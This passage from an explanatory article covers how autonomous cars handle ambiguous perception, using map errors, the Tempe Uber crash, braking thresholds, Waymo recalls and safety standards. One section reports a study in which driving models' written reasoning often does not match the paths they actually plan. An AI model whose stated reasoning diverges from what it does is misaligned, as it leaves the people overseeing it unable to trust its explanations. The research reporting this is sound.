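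A January 2026 case in Phoenix may be an example of this danger. A Waymo car carrying a passenger stopped on light-rail tracks as a train approached, then drove along them after the passenger got out. Boston 25 News' *Waymo car drives on train tracks; passenger runs from vehicle* reports that the rail line was less than a year old and the area was under construction. An outdated map could explain the car's behavior, but so could a misreading of the roadworks. SlashGear's *Waymo Car Caught On Video Cruising Down Light Rail Tracks* notes that Waymo had given no explanation.

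Roadworks can cause problems even when the map isn't at fault. In July 2026, Waymo filed a recall because its cars could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), this could happen because the cars failed to recognise the zone or wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards.

The calculation becomes safer if it allows for errors in the map. Let e be the chance that the map is out of date at this spot. For simplicity, assume that the training data contained equal numbers of trams and towers, and that the two are equally likely wherever the map is wrong. Before the vehicle looks at the image, the chance of a tram is then

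P(tram) = (1 − e) × 1/51 + e × 1/2

The table combines this with the image evidence for the tower and for the real tram.

| Chance that the map is out of date | Clock tower, image odds 1.49 to 1 | Real tram, image odds 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | 29% |
| 5% | 6% | 48% |
| 50% | 34% | 88% |

Allowing a 5 per cent chance that the map is outdated does little harm for the tower and makes a large difference for the tram. That chance should also change with what the sensors find. If they detect rails or overhead wires that are missing from the map, the map is more likely to be wrong, and the vehicle should rely on it less for everything nearby.

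### Ten images of one mistake

Treating successive camera images as independent can overstate the evidence for a tram, because they show the same tower from almost the same place. If a camera takes 10 images a second and each gives odds of 1.49 to 1 in favour of a tram, multiplying the odds gives about 55 to 1 after one second. Combined with the map's odds of 50 to 1 against a tram, that becomes 1.1 to 1, so the calculated probability of a tram rises from 3 per cent after one image to 52 per cent after ten.

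Multiplying odds across images is valid only if, for an object of a given class, an error in one image doesn't make an error in the next more likely. The clock tower doesn't meet this condition, because the rows of windows and lit clock face that misled the network in the first image also appear in the other nine.

A standard formula gives the number of independent images that n correlated ones are worth:

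effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here r is the correlation between the scores of any two images of the same object, ranging from 0 for unrelated scores to 1 for identical ones. The formula assumes the scores are normally distributed and every pair is equally correlated.

| Correlation r | Ten images are worth | Combined odds of a tram |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 images | 55 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 images | 2.1 to 1 |
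| 0.9 | 1.1 images | 1.6 to 1 |

If the errors in different images have a correlation of 0.9, even an unlimited number of images is equivalent to no more than 1.11 independent ones. Extra images do help against errors that change from one moment to the next, such as those caused by sensor noise, a flickering lamp or a wiper crossing the view.

A perception system can get better evidence by combining readings from separate objects that should agree, such as the traffic lights at an intersection. If the sun washes out one light, another at a different angle may still be readable. Levinson, Askeland and colleagues (2011) combined readings from all the lights at an intersection, which let their research car drive through signalled intersections in real traffic.

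Separate objects can also fail for a common reason. In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, and that their requests for confirmation created a backlog. Some cars waited in the street for an answer and added to the congestion. The procedure was suited to a few unrelated faults rather than a widespread outage. Waymo has since begun to give its cars information about regional outages, because an outage is good reason to expect that the next signal will be dark too.

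### What a new viewpoint adds

The vehicle can learn more about the tower by driving forward than by waiting for another image. The Siemens tram was 3.5 metres high. At 40 metres, it would look as tall in the image as a 17.5-metre tower at 200 metres. Driving 20 metres closer takes about a second and a half at 50 km/h. A stationary tram would then double in size in the image, because its distance has halved, while the tower would grow by only 11 per cent.

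Growth alone isn't always enough, because a tram moving away at 80 per cent of the car's speed would also grow by 11 per cent. The car's sideways movement helps, since a lane change of 3 metres shifts the direction of an object 40 metres away by about 4 degrees, and of one 200 metres away by less than 1 degree. The car's sensors must also measure its own movement well, because an unnoticed turn would shift everything in view.

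Motion can't resolve clean mirror images. The reflection of a parked car grows and shifts exactly as a real car behind the glass would, so motion confirms its apparent distance and makes the mistake more convincing.

### Models that reason about the scene

Motion could have shown that the lights on the truck were not fixed to the road, but not why they were there. Vision-language models may be able to explain this, because training on large collections of images and text can teach them that trucks carry equipment, without a special rule for each kind of load. Vision-language-action models produce a driving path as well as text.

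In Waymo's design, the vision-language model and the faster perception network both feed a third component, which predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path. The full-sized models are too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to reproduce their outputs, a process called distillation. Waymo says the smaller models keep the large models' advantages, but its description includes no measurements of improvement on rare scenes. Fortune (2025) reports that Waymo also found that training with EMMA, its experimental end-to-end driving model, helped with object detection.

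Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,000 unusual scenes over two years, including accidents, road closures, construction zones and bad weather. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, they compare three older driving models with four that write out their reasoning before they act. The main score compares the planned path with reference paths for several possible manoeuvres, and higher is better. The path error is the average distance from an expert's path. The last column gives the share of scenes in which the model's path matched every action in its written reasoning.

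| Model | Writes reasoning | Mean score | Median score | Mean path error | Path matches reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | No | 3.29 | 3.50 | 10.90 m | – |
| DMAD | No | 3.52 | 3.50 | 10.04 m | – |
| Epona | No | 2.74 | 2.50 | 17.67 m | – |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 3.13 | 2.50 | 22.12 m | 29% |
| OneVL | Yes | 3.91 | 3.50 | 3.70 m | 39% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Yes | 4.69 | 3.50 | 3.30 m | 16% |
| Alpamayo 2 | Yes | 5.06 | 3.50 | 2.51 m | 14% |

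Three of the four reasoning models, all except AutoVLA, did better than every older model. Scores between 3 and 5 are still poor, because they correspond to paths that ignore the instruction or have the wrong speed. Alpamayo 2 has the same median score as UniAD, so its advantage may come mainly from some of the scenes.

The gains may not have come from the reasoning. Alpamayo 2 planned best, yet its path matched its stated actions in only 14 per cent of scenes. When Wagner and colleagues removed the reasoning, some models planned better and others worse, and replacing it with nonsense had little effect. A model could therefore label the lights ahead as cargo in its reasoning and still slow down for them. However, when the stated actions conflicted with the model's own path, the actions usually scored higher, and converting them directly into a path typically improved the driving.

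These models can also invent objects. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and that a car on the road can't "refresh" a bad answer. He gave no rate, and he was criticising competitors that rely on a single end-to-end system. The risk is still plausible, because a model that has learned what usually appears at roadworks might detect a worker with a flag who isn't there. Waymo's faster network supplies the objects and their positions, while the vision-language model adds a hint about their meaning, which should limit the harm from an invented object. The mirror tests showed that reflections also remain a weakness.

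Rare scenes remain difficult even for models with general knowledge. *VLADriver-RAG* (2026) describes them as a shared bottleneck for vision-language and vision-language-action models, because what a model learns in training often fails to carry over to situations that were rare in its training. The paper proposes letting the model look up similar past scenes while it drives. Searching raw images would take too much computation for a system that must respond within milliseconds.

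How much a delay matters depends on the object. At 80 miles an hour, a car travels 36 metres while waiting one second for an answer. That answer would still have been useful behind the truck, because the lights were still ahead. It would come too late for a picture of a stop sign that the car first detects 30 metres away. Business Insider describes a Tesla that repeatedly stopped in the middle of a road at the same spot, apparently because of a stop sign pictured on a billboard. A slow model could help with a fixed object like this if the fleet stored its answer in the map for the next car and someone checked that the billboard still showed the same picture.

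## Choosing an action when the label stays uncertain

A car travelling at 45 miles an hour covers 20 metres a second, so its planner often has to choose a speed and a path before the software has settled on a label for what is ahead. The best-documented failure of this kind happened in Tempe on 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian. Using the vehicle's logs, the NTSB published the labels and predicted paths that the software gave the pedestrian in the last seconds before impact.

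### Five seconds in Tempe

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had converted a Volvo XC90 into a test vehicle with a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. Shortly before 10 p.m., the car was driving itself in the right-hand lane of a dry, lit road, with an operator behind the wheel. A woman pushing a bicycle was crossing from the median on the left, where there was no crosswalk. The car's software used the label "other" for unknown objects.

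| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
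| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its label. A vehicle's goal, for example, was to follow its lane. Whenever the woman's label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It then usually predicted that she would stay where she was. If the label lasted a moment, the software instead predicted that she would travel along the left lane, beside the car. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, and the planner ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

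At 1.5 seconds before impact, she was partly in the car's lane and the label was "other" again. The planner prepared to steer around her on the right, which would have made sense for a stationary object, but she was walking to the right. Three tenths of a second later, that manoeuvre was no longer possible.

### Why the changes mattered more than the wrong labels

The NTSB gives three reasons for the bad predictions. The software never identified the woman as a pedestrian, it discarded her tracking history each time it changed her label, and it could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk.

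Losing her position history probably did the most harm, because her movement was easy to measure. The lane widths suggest that she walked about 9 metres between the first detection and the impact, at about 1.6 metres a second. One second of lidar tracking would have shown her moving steadily towards the car's lane. If the software had wrongly labelled her a bicycle the whole time, it would still have had those positions to use.

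There was also time to use them. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the sensors had been detecting her for three seconds and the car was still about 50 metres from the point of collision. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, and the rate at which braking could increase to 5 metres per second cubed. Within those limits, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres.

A stable label would not always have been enough. If the label had stayed "other", the software would have treated the object as stationary however far it moved. With a constant "vehicle" label, the software might have given the goal of following the lane more weight than the object's sideways movement.

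### The delay before braking

Uber's software classed a situation as an emergency when avoiding a collision would take harder or more sudden braking than those limits allowed. It then withheld braking for one second so that it could check the hazard and the operator could take over, although no alert told her to. Uber had added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres.

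If braking within the limits could still prevent the collision after that second, the car braked. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, without braking hard to lessen the impact.

In Tempe, the delay began 1.2 seconds before impact and ended 0.2 seconds before it. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour. Once the brakes are fully on, braking at Uber's limit slows a car by about 16 miles an hour each second, so braking during the delay could have reduced the force of the crash.

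### The operator and the company

Suppressing false alarms in this way left the operator as the main protection in an emergency. Video shows that for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds, she was looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, and named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause.

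It also found that Uber had contributed to the crash by assessing risk inadequately, overseeing operators poorly and failing to address automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one about five months earlier. It rarely reviewed the cabin videos and had no dedicated safety division. The hazard was foreseeable, because the test fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times and operators said they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks.

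Volvo's own emergency braking might have helped, but Uber had it switch off whenever the self-driving software was on, because the two systems' radars could interfere and there was no way to prioritize conflicting brake commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates how well the system would have worked that night.

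### A threshold for braking

Uber's delay was an attempt to balance false stops against missed obstacles, and a simple calculation makes that balance explicit. Let p be the probability that a real obstacle is ahead, F the loss from a false stop and M the loss from missing a real obstacle, with no loss from stopping for a real one.

expected cost of braking = (1 − p) × F

expected cost of driving on = p × M

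Braking is better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

If missing an obstacle is 999 times as bad as stopping for nothing, the car minimizes expected harm by stopping whenever the probability of a real obstacle is above 1 / (1 + 999) = 0.001. With this threshold, a car that passes 100 posters a day and gives each a 0.01 probability of being a real obstacle stops 100 times a day.

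The rule may still be sound. If the scores were calibrated, one in every 100 such figures would be a real person, and it would be worth accepting a total loss of 99 from 99 false stops to avoid a loss of 999. But all 100 are posters, so the score is too high for this kind of object. This error of one percentage point would hardly matter in a benchmark, but it makes the car stop too often to be drivable.

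Raising the threshold to 0.02 would prevent these stops, but it would also imply that missing a person is only 49 times as bad as stopping for nothing. It is safer to use better evidence, such as lidar returns from a flat panel, which could lower the estimated probability that a poster is a person to below 0.001 without changing how the car responds to a real person.

*Symbolic Perception Risk in Autonomous Driving* applies similar reasoning to traffic signs, where some wrong labels are worse than others. Misreading a 30 mph limit as a stop sign is more dangerous than misreading it as a 15 mph limit. The method assigns a penalty to each combination of true and chosen label, then picks the label with the lowest risk, which may not be the most probable one. It measures risk as conditional value at risk, the average penalty over the worst outcomes, which make up a chosen fraction of all outcomes.

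Averaging over only the worst outcomes makes a car more cautious. For a figure scored at 0.01, driving on leads to a loss of 999 in 1 per cent of cases. The average loss is 9.99 over all cases, but 99.9 over the worst 10 per cent. The loss from stopping is still 1, so the braking threshold falls from 0.001 to about 0.0001, and the car would stop for even more posters.

### What the threshold leaves out

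The harm from a false stop or a missed obstacle depends on the situation. A false stop on an empty street wastes a few seconds, but with another car close behind it can cause a rear-end crash like those in the mirror simulations. Hitting a missed obstacle at 5 miles an hour is usually much less serious than hitting one at 40.

The rule also allows only two actions, but a car can slow gently while it collects more evidence. Suppose slowing adds a loss of 0.05, and after a closer look the car misses 1 in 1,000 real people and mistakes 2 per cent of posters for people. The table gives the losses for a figure scored at 0.01.

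| Action | Cost if it is a poster | Cost if it is a person | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0 | 999 | 9.99 |
| Brake hard | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Slow gently and look again | 0.07 | 1.05 | 0.08 |

Slowing carries by far the lowest penalty. Over 100 posters, the car would slow 100 times and stop about twice. This result holds only if the closer look provides new evidence. If the same camera detector makes the same mistake at every distance, the car slows for each poster and then stops anyway, for a penalty of 1.05 per poster.

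### Complaints about phantom braking

The largest public record of unexpected slowing comes from the Tesla investigation that NHTSA opened on 16 February 2022. Complaints about 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars had begun to increase the previous November. The opening notice, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022), lists no crashes. The closing summary, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), revises the number of complaints when the investigation opened from 354 to 314.

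The agency closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla. By then it covered 695,000 cars. NHTSA had received 1,182 reports directly and 25,731 from Tesla, or 25,900 after removing duplicates. Drivers typically said the car slowed by 10 to 20 miles an hour within one to three seconds at highway speed, with nothing ahead in their lane. Many mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars didn't stop completely or leave their lanes.

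NHTSA identified no collisions and judged the demonstrated hazard to be low. It closed the case but said that doing so did not rule out a defect. Reports had fallen to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Tesla had released software updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022, which may explain part of the fall. But complaints also rose and fell with media coverage, and owners may stop reporting a fault they have got used to. Some of Tesla's data matched the timing of its removal of radar in mid-2021, but that doesn't establish the cause.

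None of the 25,900 reports describes a crash, which is fairly strong evidence that a brief slowdown rarely causes one. If the reports were a random sample, the crash rate would probably be below about 1 in 8,600. But they can't be used to calculate phantom braking per mile, because the summary doesn't include the distance driven with the system on. They also describe cars with a driver who could press the accelerator, which nobody on board could do in a driverless taxi that stopped completely, as a test vehicle reportedly did for a bus advertisement.

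### Treating every solid shape as an obstacle

Class-free obstacle detection avoids much of the labelling problem. The software uses lidar or estimated depth to find which parts of the space ahead are occupied, and keeps the car out of them. It can avoid a solid object without identifying it as a tram or a clock tower. A poster beside the road doesn't block the lane, whatever it shows.

Reflections can defeat this method, as the phantom obstacles in the mirror experiments showed. Harmless objects such as plastic bags, piles of leaves and clouds of steam can also produce lidar returns, and a car that stopped for all of them would be a hazard. The software therefore has to estimate how much harm a collision would do, which again depends on what the object is.

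According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in a Phoenix alley on 21 May 2024. The Robot Report says the car was moving at 8 miles an hour and the poles stood level with the road instead of behind a kerb. Waymo's software had given the pole a "low damage score". The company recalled the software in 672 vehicles, corrected the score and updated its map to account better for the edge of the alley.

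*The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), a critical blog post, asks how such a score could have passed peer review, simulation and road testing. It suggests that the car might have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble, and that the error mattered only when the car pulled over into space marked as safe on the map. This is a guess, but it would explain why ordinary driving had not exposed the fault.

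Some hazards have no solid shape. In a freeway construction zone like those in the recall Waymo filed with NHTSA in July 2026, a detector that looks only for solid objects could find every cone and still treat the gap between two cones as open road.

### Keeping several labels alive

A tracker can keep one history for an object and attach several possible labels to it, each with a probability. The tracker then keeps its record of the object's movement when the most probable label changes, and that record can help correct the label. In the made-up example below, the tracker detects an object moving steadily sideways across the road. It multiplies each label's probability by the chance that an object of that kind would move this way, then rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent.

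| Label | Probability before | Chance of this movement | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 40% | 1% | 3% |
| Bicycle | 30% | 10% | 24% |
| Pedestrian | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Other | 20% | 20% | 32% |

The label "pedestrian" goes from least likely to most likely. The planner doesn't have to wait for this change, because it can compute the object's path under each label and allow for any path that leads into the car's lane.

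After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The simulation doesn't show how much keeping the earlier positions helped, because the new software also labelled her correctly. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but it was then testing at no more than 25 miles an hour.

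Keeping more labels for an object means computing more possible paths, and it can make a car too cautious. On a busy street, almost any parked car might pull out and almost anyone on the pavement might step into the road. A car that avoided all those paths would hardly move, so its planner has to weigh each path by its probability and likely harm.

### A correct label with the wrong motion

Keeping several possible labels also doesn't help if the software misjudges how a correctly identified object will move. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was driving in the centre turn lane, pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The pickup stuck out into the lane to the right, and a Waymo car coming up behind in that lane hit it. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

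Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the software may have wrongly predicted the motion of a towed vehicle that stayed at an angle to the vehicle towing it. Waymo updated all 444 affected vehicles between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024, and filed the recall in February.

The pickup was a solid vehicle in plain view, so neither a better label nor class-free detection would necessarily have prevented the collisions. The system had to treat the pickup and the tow truck as one combination, with the tow truck determining where the pickup would go. A tracker could also have compared its predictions with the pickup's movement. If an object repeatedly fails to move as predicted, the planner can leave extra room and assume the object will keep moving as it has been.

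Waymo described such encounters as exceptionally rare, and the configuration probably is. But the cars shared the same software, so after one misjudged the pickup, the next car to approach it was likely to make the same mistake. A fleet operator could reduce this danger by warning other cars about the location immediately after a collision.

### Slowing to gain time

Slowing early gives the sensors more time to observe an object before the car must decide whether to brake hard. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h detects a figure 50 metres ahead that it can't identify with confidence, and its emergency braking rate is 7 metres per second squared. If it keeps its speed, it has 2.6 seconds before it must brake hard to stop in time. If it immediately starts braking gently at 1.5 metres per second squared, it has 4.3 seconds. These times leave out the delay before the brakes respond.

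The extra time gained by slowing down is useful only if the car stops when the doubt remains. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, but drove in at reduced speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads, where the water could cause a loss of control.

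The car's sensors had detected the hazard, but the car chose the wrong action. As an interim remedy, Waymo kept its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. For water or a possible pedestrian, the planner needs to identify the last point where braking would still stop the car in time, and brake there if the probability of danger is above the threshold.

### Asking a person

A driverless car can also ask a remote assistant, who looks at the camera images and replies. This works best when the car has already stopped, because a car moving at 50 km/h travels 139 metres during a ten-second wait for an answer. Many cars may need help at once, as happened during the San Francisco power cut. The assistant may also be no better than the car at recognising a clean reflection in a camera image.

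A remote assistant can also be wrong about something in plain view. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was loading children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent an assistant in Michigan a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). There was no crash. These findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not determined why the assistant gave that answer. Four human drivers had already passed the bus, which may have made the signals seem to be off.

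Waymo had already issued a recall over school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped or began to stop for a bus, then drove on while its signals were still active. Waymo updated the software on 17 November 2025 and said its cars now did better than human drivers in this situation. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the Austin school district still reported five more incidents that month. In the January case, the car correctly stopped, but the assistant's answer reversed that decision.

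A safer system would treat the answer as evidence instead of a command. Suppose the car's software gives a 90 per cent probability that the bus's signals are active, and assistants answer such questions wrongly 2 per cent of the time. After a "No", the odds are 9 × 0.02 / 0.98 = 0.18 to 1, so there is still a 16 per cent chance that children are boarding. That is far above any sensible threshold for driving on. The car is already stationary, so waiting for a second answer or for the bus to leave would do little harm.

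## Judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable

Even a car with good sensors and a cautious planner will sometimes brake for a reflection. Its developer has to decide whether this happens rarely enough for the car to go on the road, and then convince a regulator or an independent assessor. Traditional safety engineering is of limited help because it is mostly about finding broken parts, and a camera that records a sharp image of a reflected car is working correctly.

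### Hazards without a fault

Carmakers use the ISO 26262 standards to deal with faults such as a failed chip. *Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), published as ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without such faults (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022). It attributes these hazards to two kinds of insufficiency. An insufficiency of specification means the developers left something out when they defined what the system should do, such as how to treat reflections. A performance insufficiency means the system can't do what they intended.

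An insufficiency causes trouble only when a triggering condition activates it. In ISO's example, an automatic emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is the circumstance that led to the mistake, not the mistake itself.

The table applies the same scheme to a shop window on a bend.

| Step in ISO 21448 | Shop window |
|---|---|
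| Triggering condition | Low sun lights a parked car, and a large pane in front of a dark shop reflects it |
| Performance insufficiency | The detector can't tell the reflection from a real car |
| Output insufficiency | The detector reports a car on the road ahead |
| Hazardous behaviour | The vehicle brakes hard |
| Harm | A driver following closely hits it from behind |

In a vehicle with only cameras, the detector's weakness can cause the braking by itself. If the vehicle also has lidar, which would normally detect the goods inside the shop, the braking may require a second weakness, such as an inability to recognise reflections from coated glass. Multiplying the two sensors' error rates would be wrong, because one coated pane can mislead both.

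ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats. A developer following it therefore has to consider reflections from an ordinary shop window, but probably not from a mirror that someone has put up to stop cars, although the sensors would record much the same thing in both cases.

### Four areas of scenarios

The standard divides scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous, as the software company Ansys explains in *What is SOTIF*. The table lists the resulting areas by their usual numbers, with made-up examples for one vehicle.

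| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: it correctly ignores reflections in plain glass | Area 2: it brakes for reflections in coated glass at sunset |
| Unknown | Area 4: nobody has tested polished stone, which it would handle | Area 3: nobody has tested curved windows, for which it would brake |

According to *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* by ASAM, an association that develops standards for vehicle testing, the goal is to prove that the vehicle behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet unknown unsafe ones. Testing can move a scenario from area 3 (unknown and unsafe) to area 2 (known and unsafe), but only a change to the vehicle or to where it drives can then move it to area 1 (known and safe). A productive test programme therefore makes the list of known hazards longer at first. If a programme finds nothing,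 area 3 may be small, or the team may have looked in the wrong places.

Suppose a test vehicle brakes beside a bank with a new glass front. A hazard list such as CV-HAZOP might have suggested the problem earlier, but nobody had tested it, so the scenario was in area 3. The team returns at different hours and finds that the vehicle brakes only when the sun is low, which moves the scenario to area 2. The operator can temporarily keep its vehicles off that street in the late afternoon. For a lasting fix, the developers can add a check for a real car at the position that the reflection implies.

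The team then tests the sensors, the planner and the whole vehicle. Standard simulators are little help in testing the lidar, because they leave out the phantoms that glass produces. The team also has to check that the fix doesn't remove detections of real people behind glass. If the fix involves retraining the detector, the new version needs validating again, according to a United Nations paper on AI in vehicles summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

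If the vehicle passes, the scenario moves to area 1, but it may not stay there. In a thesis on SOTIF, Adee describes the road as an "open context" that keeps changing. For example, the bank could replace its glass, or a shop across the street could install a bright sign. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 added a clause on monitoring vehicles after release, which gives the developer a way to notice such changes.

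The ISO standard gives no figures for how much risk is acceptable or how much testing is enough. The developer sets an acceptance criterion, for instance a tolerable accident rate per kilometre derived from traffic statistics. The developer then chooses a validation target, such as a number of hours of driving without hazardous behaviour, as evidence that the vehicle meets the criterion.

### What UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 add

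UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, focuses on the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The standard lists topics, called prompts, and the developer has to address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. The prompts on perception include the choice of object classes and the effects of false positives and false negatives. The prompts on machine learning include whether the training data represents the conditions in which the vehicle will drive.

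For the shop window, the developer might claim that reflections don't cause hard braking, and support this with tests on many kinds of glass. UL 4600 also requires indicators that show whether such claims still hold after release. One could be how often per 1,000 hours the vehicle brakes for a car that turns out not to exist. UL 4600 sets no pass mark for this number, so the indicator's usefulness depends heavily on having a sceptical assessor.

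ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies the ideas of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to machine learning. It covers the whole life of a dataset, from deciding what it must contain to maintaining it, so labelling rules become a matter of safety. If annotators label reflected cars as real ones, the developer has to consider the labels, as well as the network, as a possible cause of hazardous braking.

### What 300 clean scenes prove

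Suppose the improved vehicle passes 300 independent shop-window scenes without an error. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. The highest error rate that remains plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

The test therefore supports only the claim that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of scenes. The table gives the approximate number of scenes needed to support claims of lower rates.

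| Error rate below | Scenes needed with no errors | Scenes needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 |

A good vehicle can easily fail such a test. With a true error rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 300 scenes without an error. A team may therefore be tempted to keep testing until a version passes. If it tests ten software versions, each with an error rate of 1 per cent, on fresh scenes, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will pass. A regulator needs to know about the failed attempts as well as the successful one.

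An error rate of 1 per cent may also be far too high. A vehicle that passes 20 strong reflections an hour and brakes for 1 per cent of them brakes unnecessarily once every five hours. If the acceptance criterion were one such event in 10,000 hours, the error rate would have to be below 1 in 200,000. Demonstrating that would take about 600,000 independent reflections without an error, or 30,000 hours of driving.

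### Three hundred scenes from one street

The calculation assumes that each scene is drawn independently from the shop windows the vehicle will meet. Scenes from one street may share the same glass, building style, sun angle and parked cars, so a vehicle that handles one will probably handle the next. If every window had identical glass and the vehicle handled either all of them or none, the 300 scenes would provide no more evidence than one.

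The formula used earlier for repeated images of the clock tower gives a rough estimate of the effect in less extreme cases. The table uses an assumed correlation of 0.5 between results from the same street and zero between results from different streets.

| Where the 300 scenes come from | Independent scenes they are worth | Error rate supported |
|---|---|---|
| 300 streets, one scene each | 300 | Below 1% |
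| 30 streets, 10 scenes each | 55 | Below 5% |
| 10 streets, 30 scenes each | 19 | Below 14% |
| One street | 2 | Below 78% |

Developers don't know the real correlation in advance and may not be able to estimate it from a test that produced no errors, so testing on more streets is safer. Changing the weather or time of day in a simulator also produces more scenes, but they all have the same windows.

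### Kinds of ambiguity nobody has tested

Testing on more shop windows can't give an error rate for the polished side of a moving bus, because the team drew its scenes from a population that didn't include buses. Adding buses to the test solves that problem only for buses. Area 3 is so hard to measure because the developers would have to sample from scenarios they haven't thought of.

They can, however, estimate how often new kinds still turn up in ordinary driving. A formula by the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing gives

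chance that the next scene is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / all scenes recorded

If reviewers find 2,000 ambiguous scenes in a random sample of driving, and 14 kinds appear exactly once, about 0.7 per cent of future ambiguous scenes should be of a new kind. The estimate doesn't show how the vehicle would respond to them. It also depends on how finely the reviewers sort the scenes into kinds and whether they notice the scenes at all.

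### Approval rules in late 2026

| Jurisdiction | Status of rules for driverless vehicles | Direct test of perception | Safety argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | Adopted in June 2026 | No numerical thresholds in the draft | Required |
| European Union | In force since 2022, amended in 2026 | Yes, through driving scenarios | Required |
| United Kingdom | Act passed in 2024, with detailed rules to follow | None in the Act | Evidence of safe and legal driving |
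| United States | No federal approval scheme | Only through braking tests in a general standard | Not required federally |

The UN forum on vehicle rules adopted the same requirements under two treaties on 24 June 2026. Countries in the 1958 agreement accept one another's approvals, while those in the 1998 agreement, including the United States and China, do not. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that an official told AFP he expected the rules to take effect in January 2027. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that they will take effect in roughly a month. The dates may differ because the treaties have different procedures.

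The draft quoted in the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) required a system to "detect and respond to objects and events" relevant to driving, but set no numerical thresholds. A meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) confirms that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Authorities can still demand demonstrations or extra tests.

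The UN benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* allows manufacturers to apply it in different ways. This matters for reflections because a vehicle could crash less often than human drivers overall and still brake for shop windows that hardly any driver would notice. Details may change, since SOTIF is on the agenda of a follow-up group listed by GlobalAutoRegs for December 2026.

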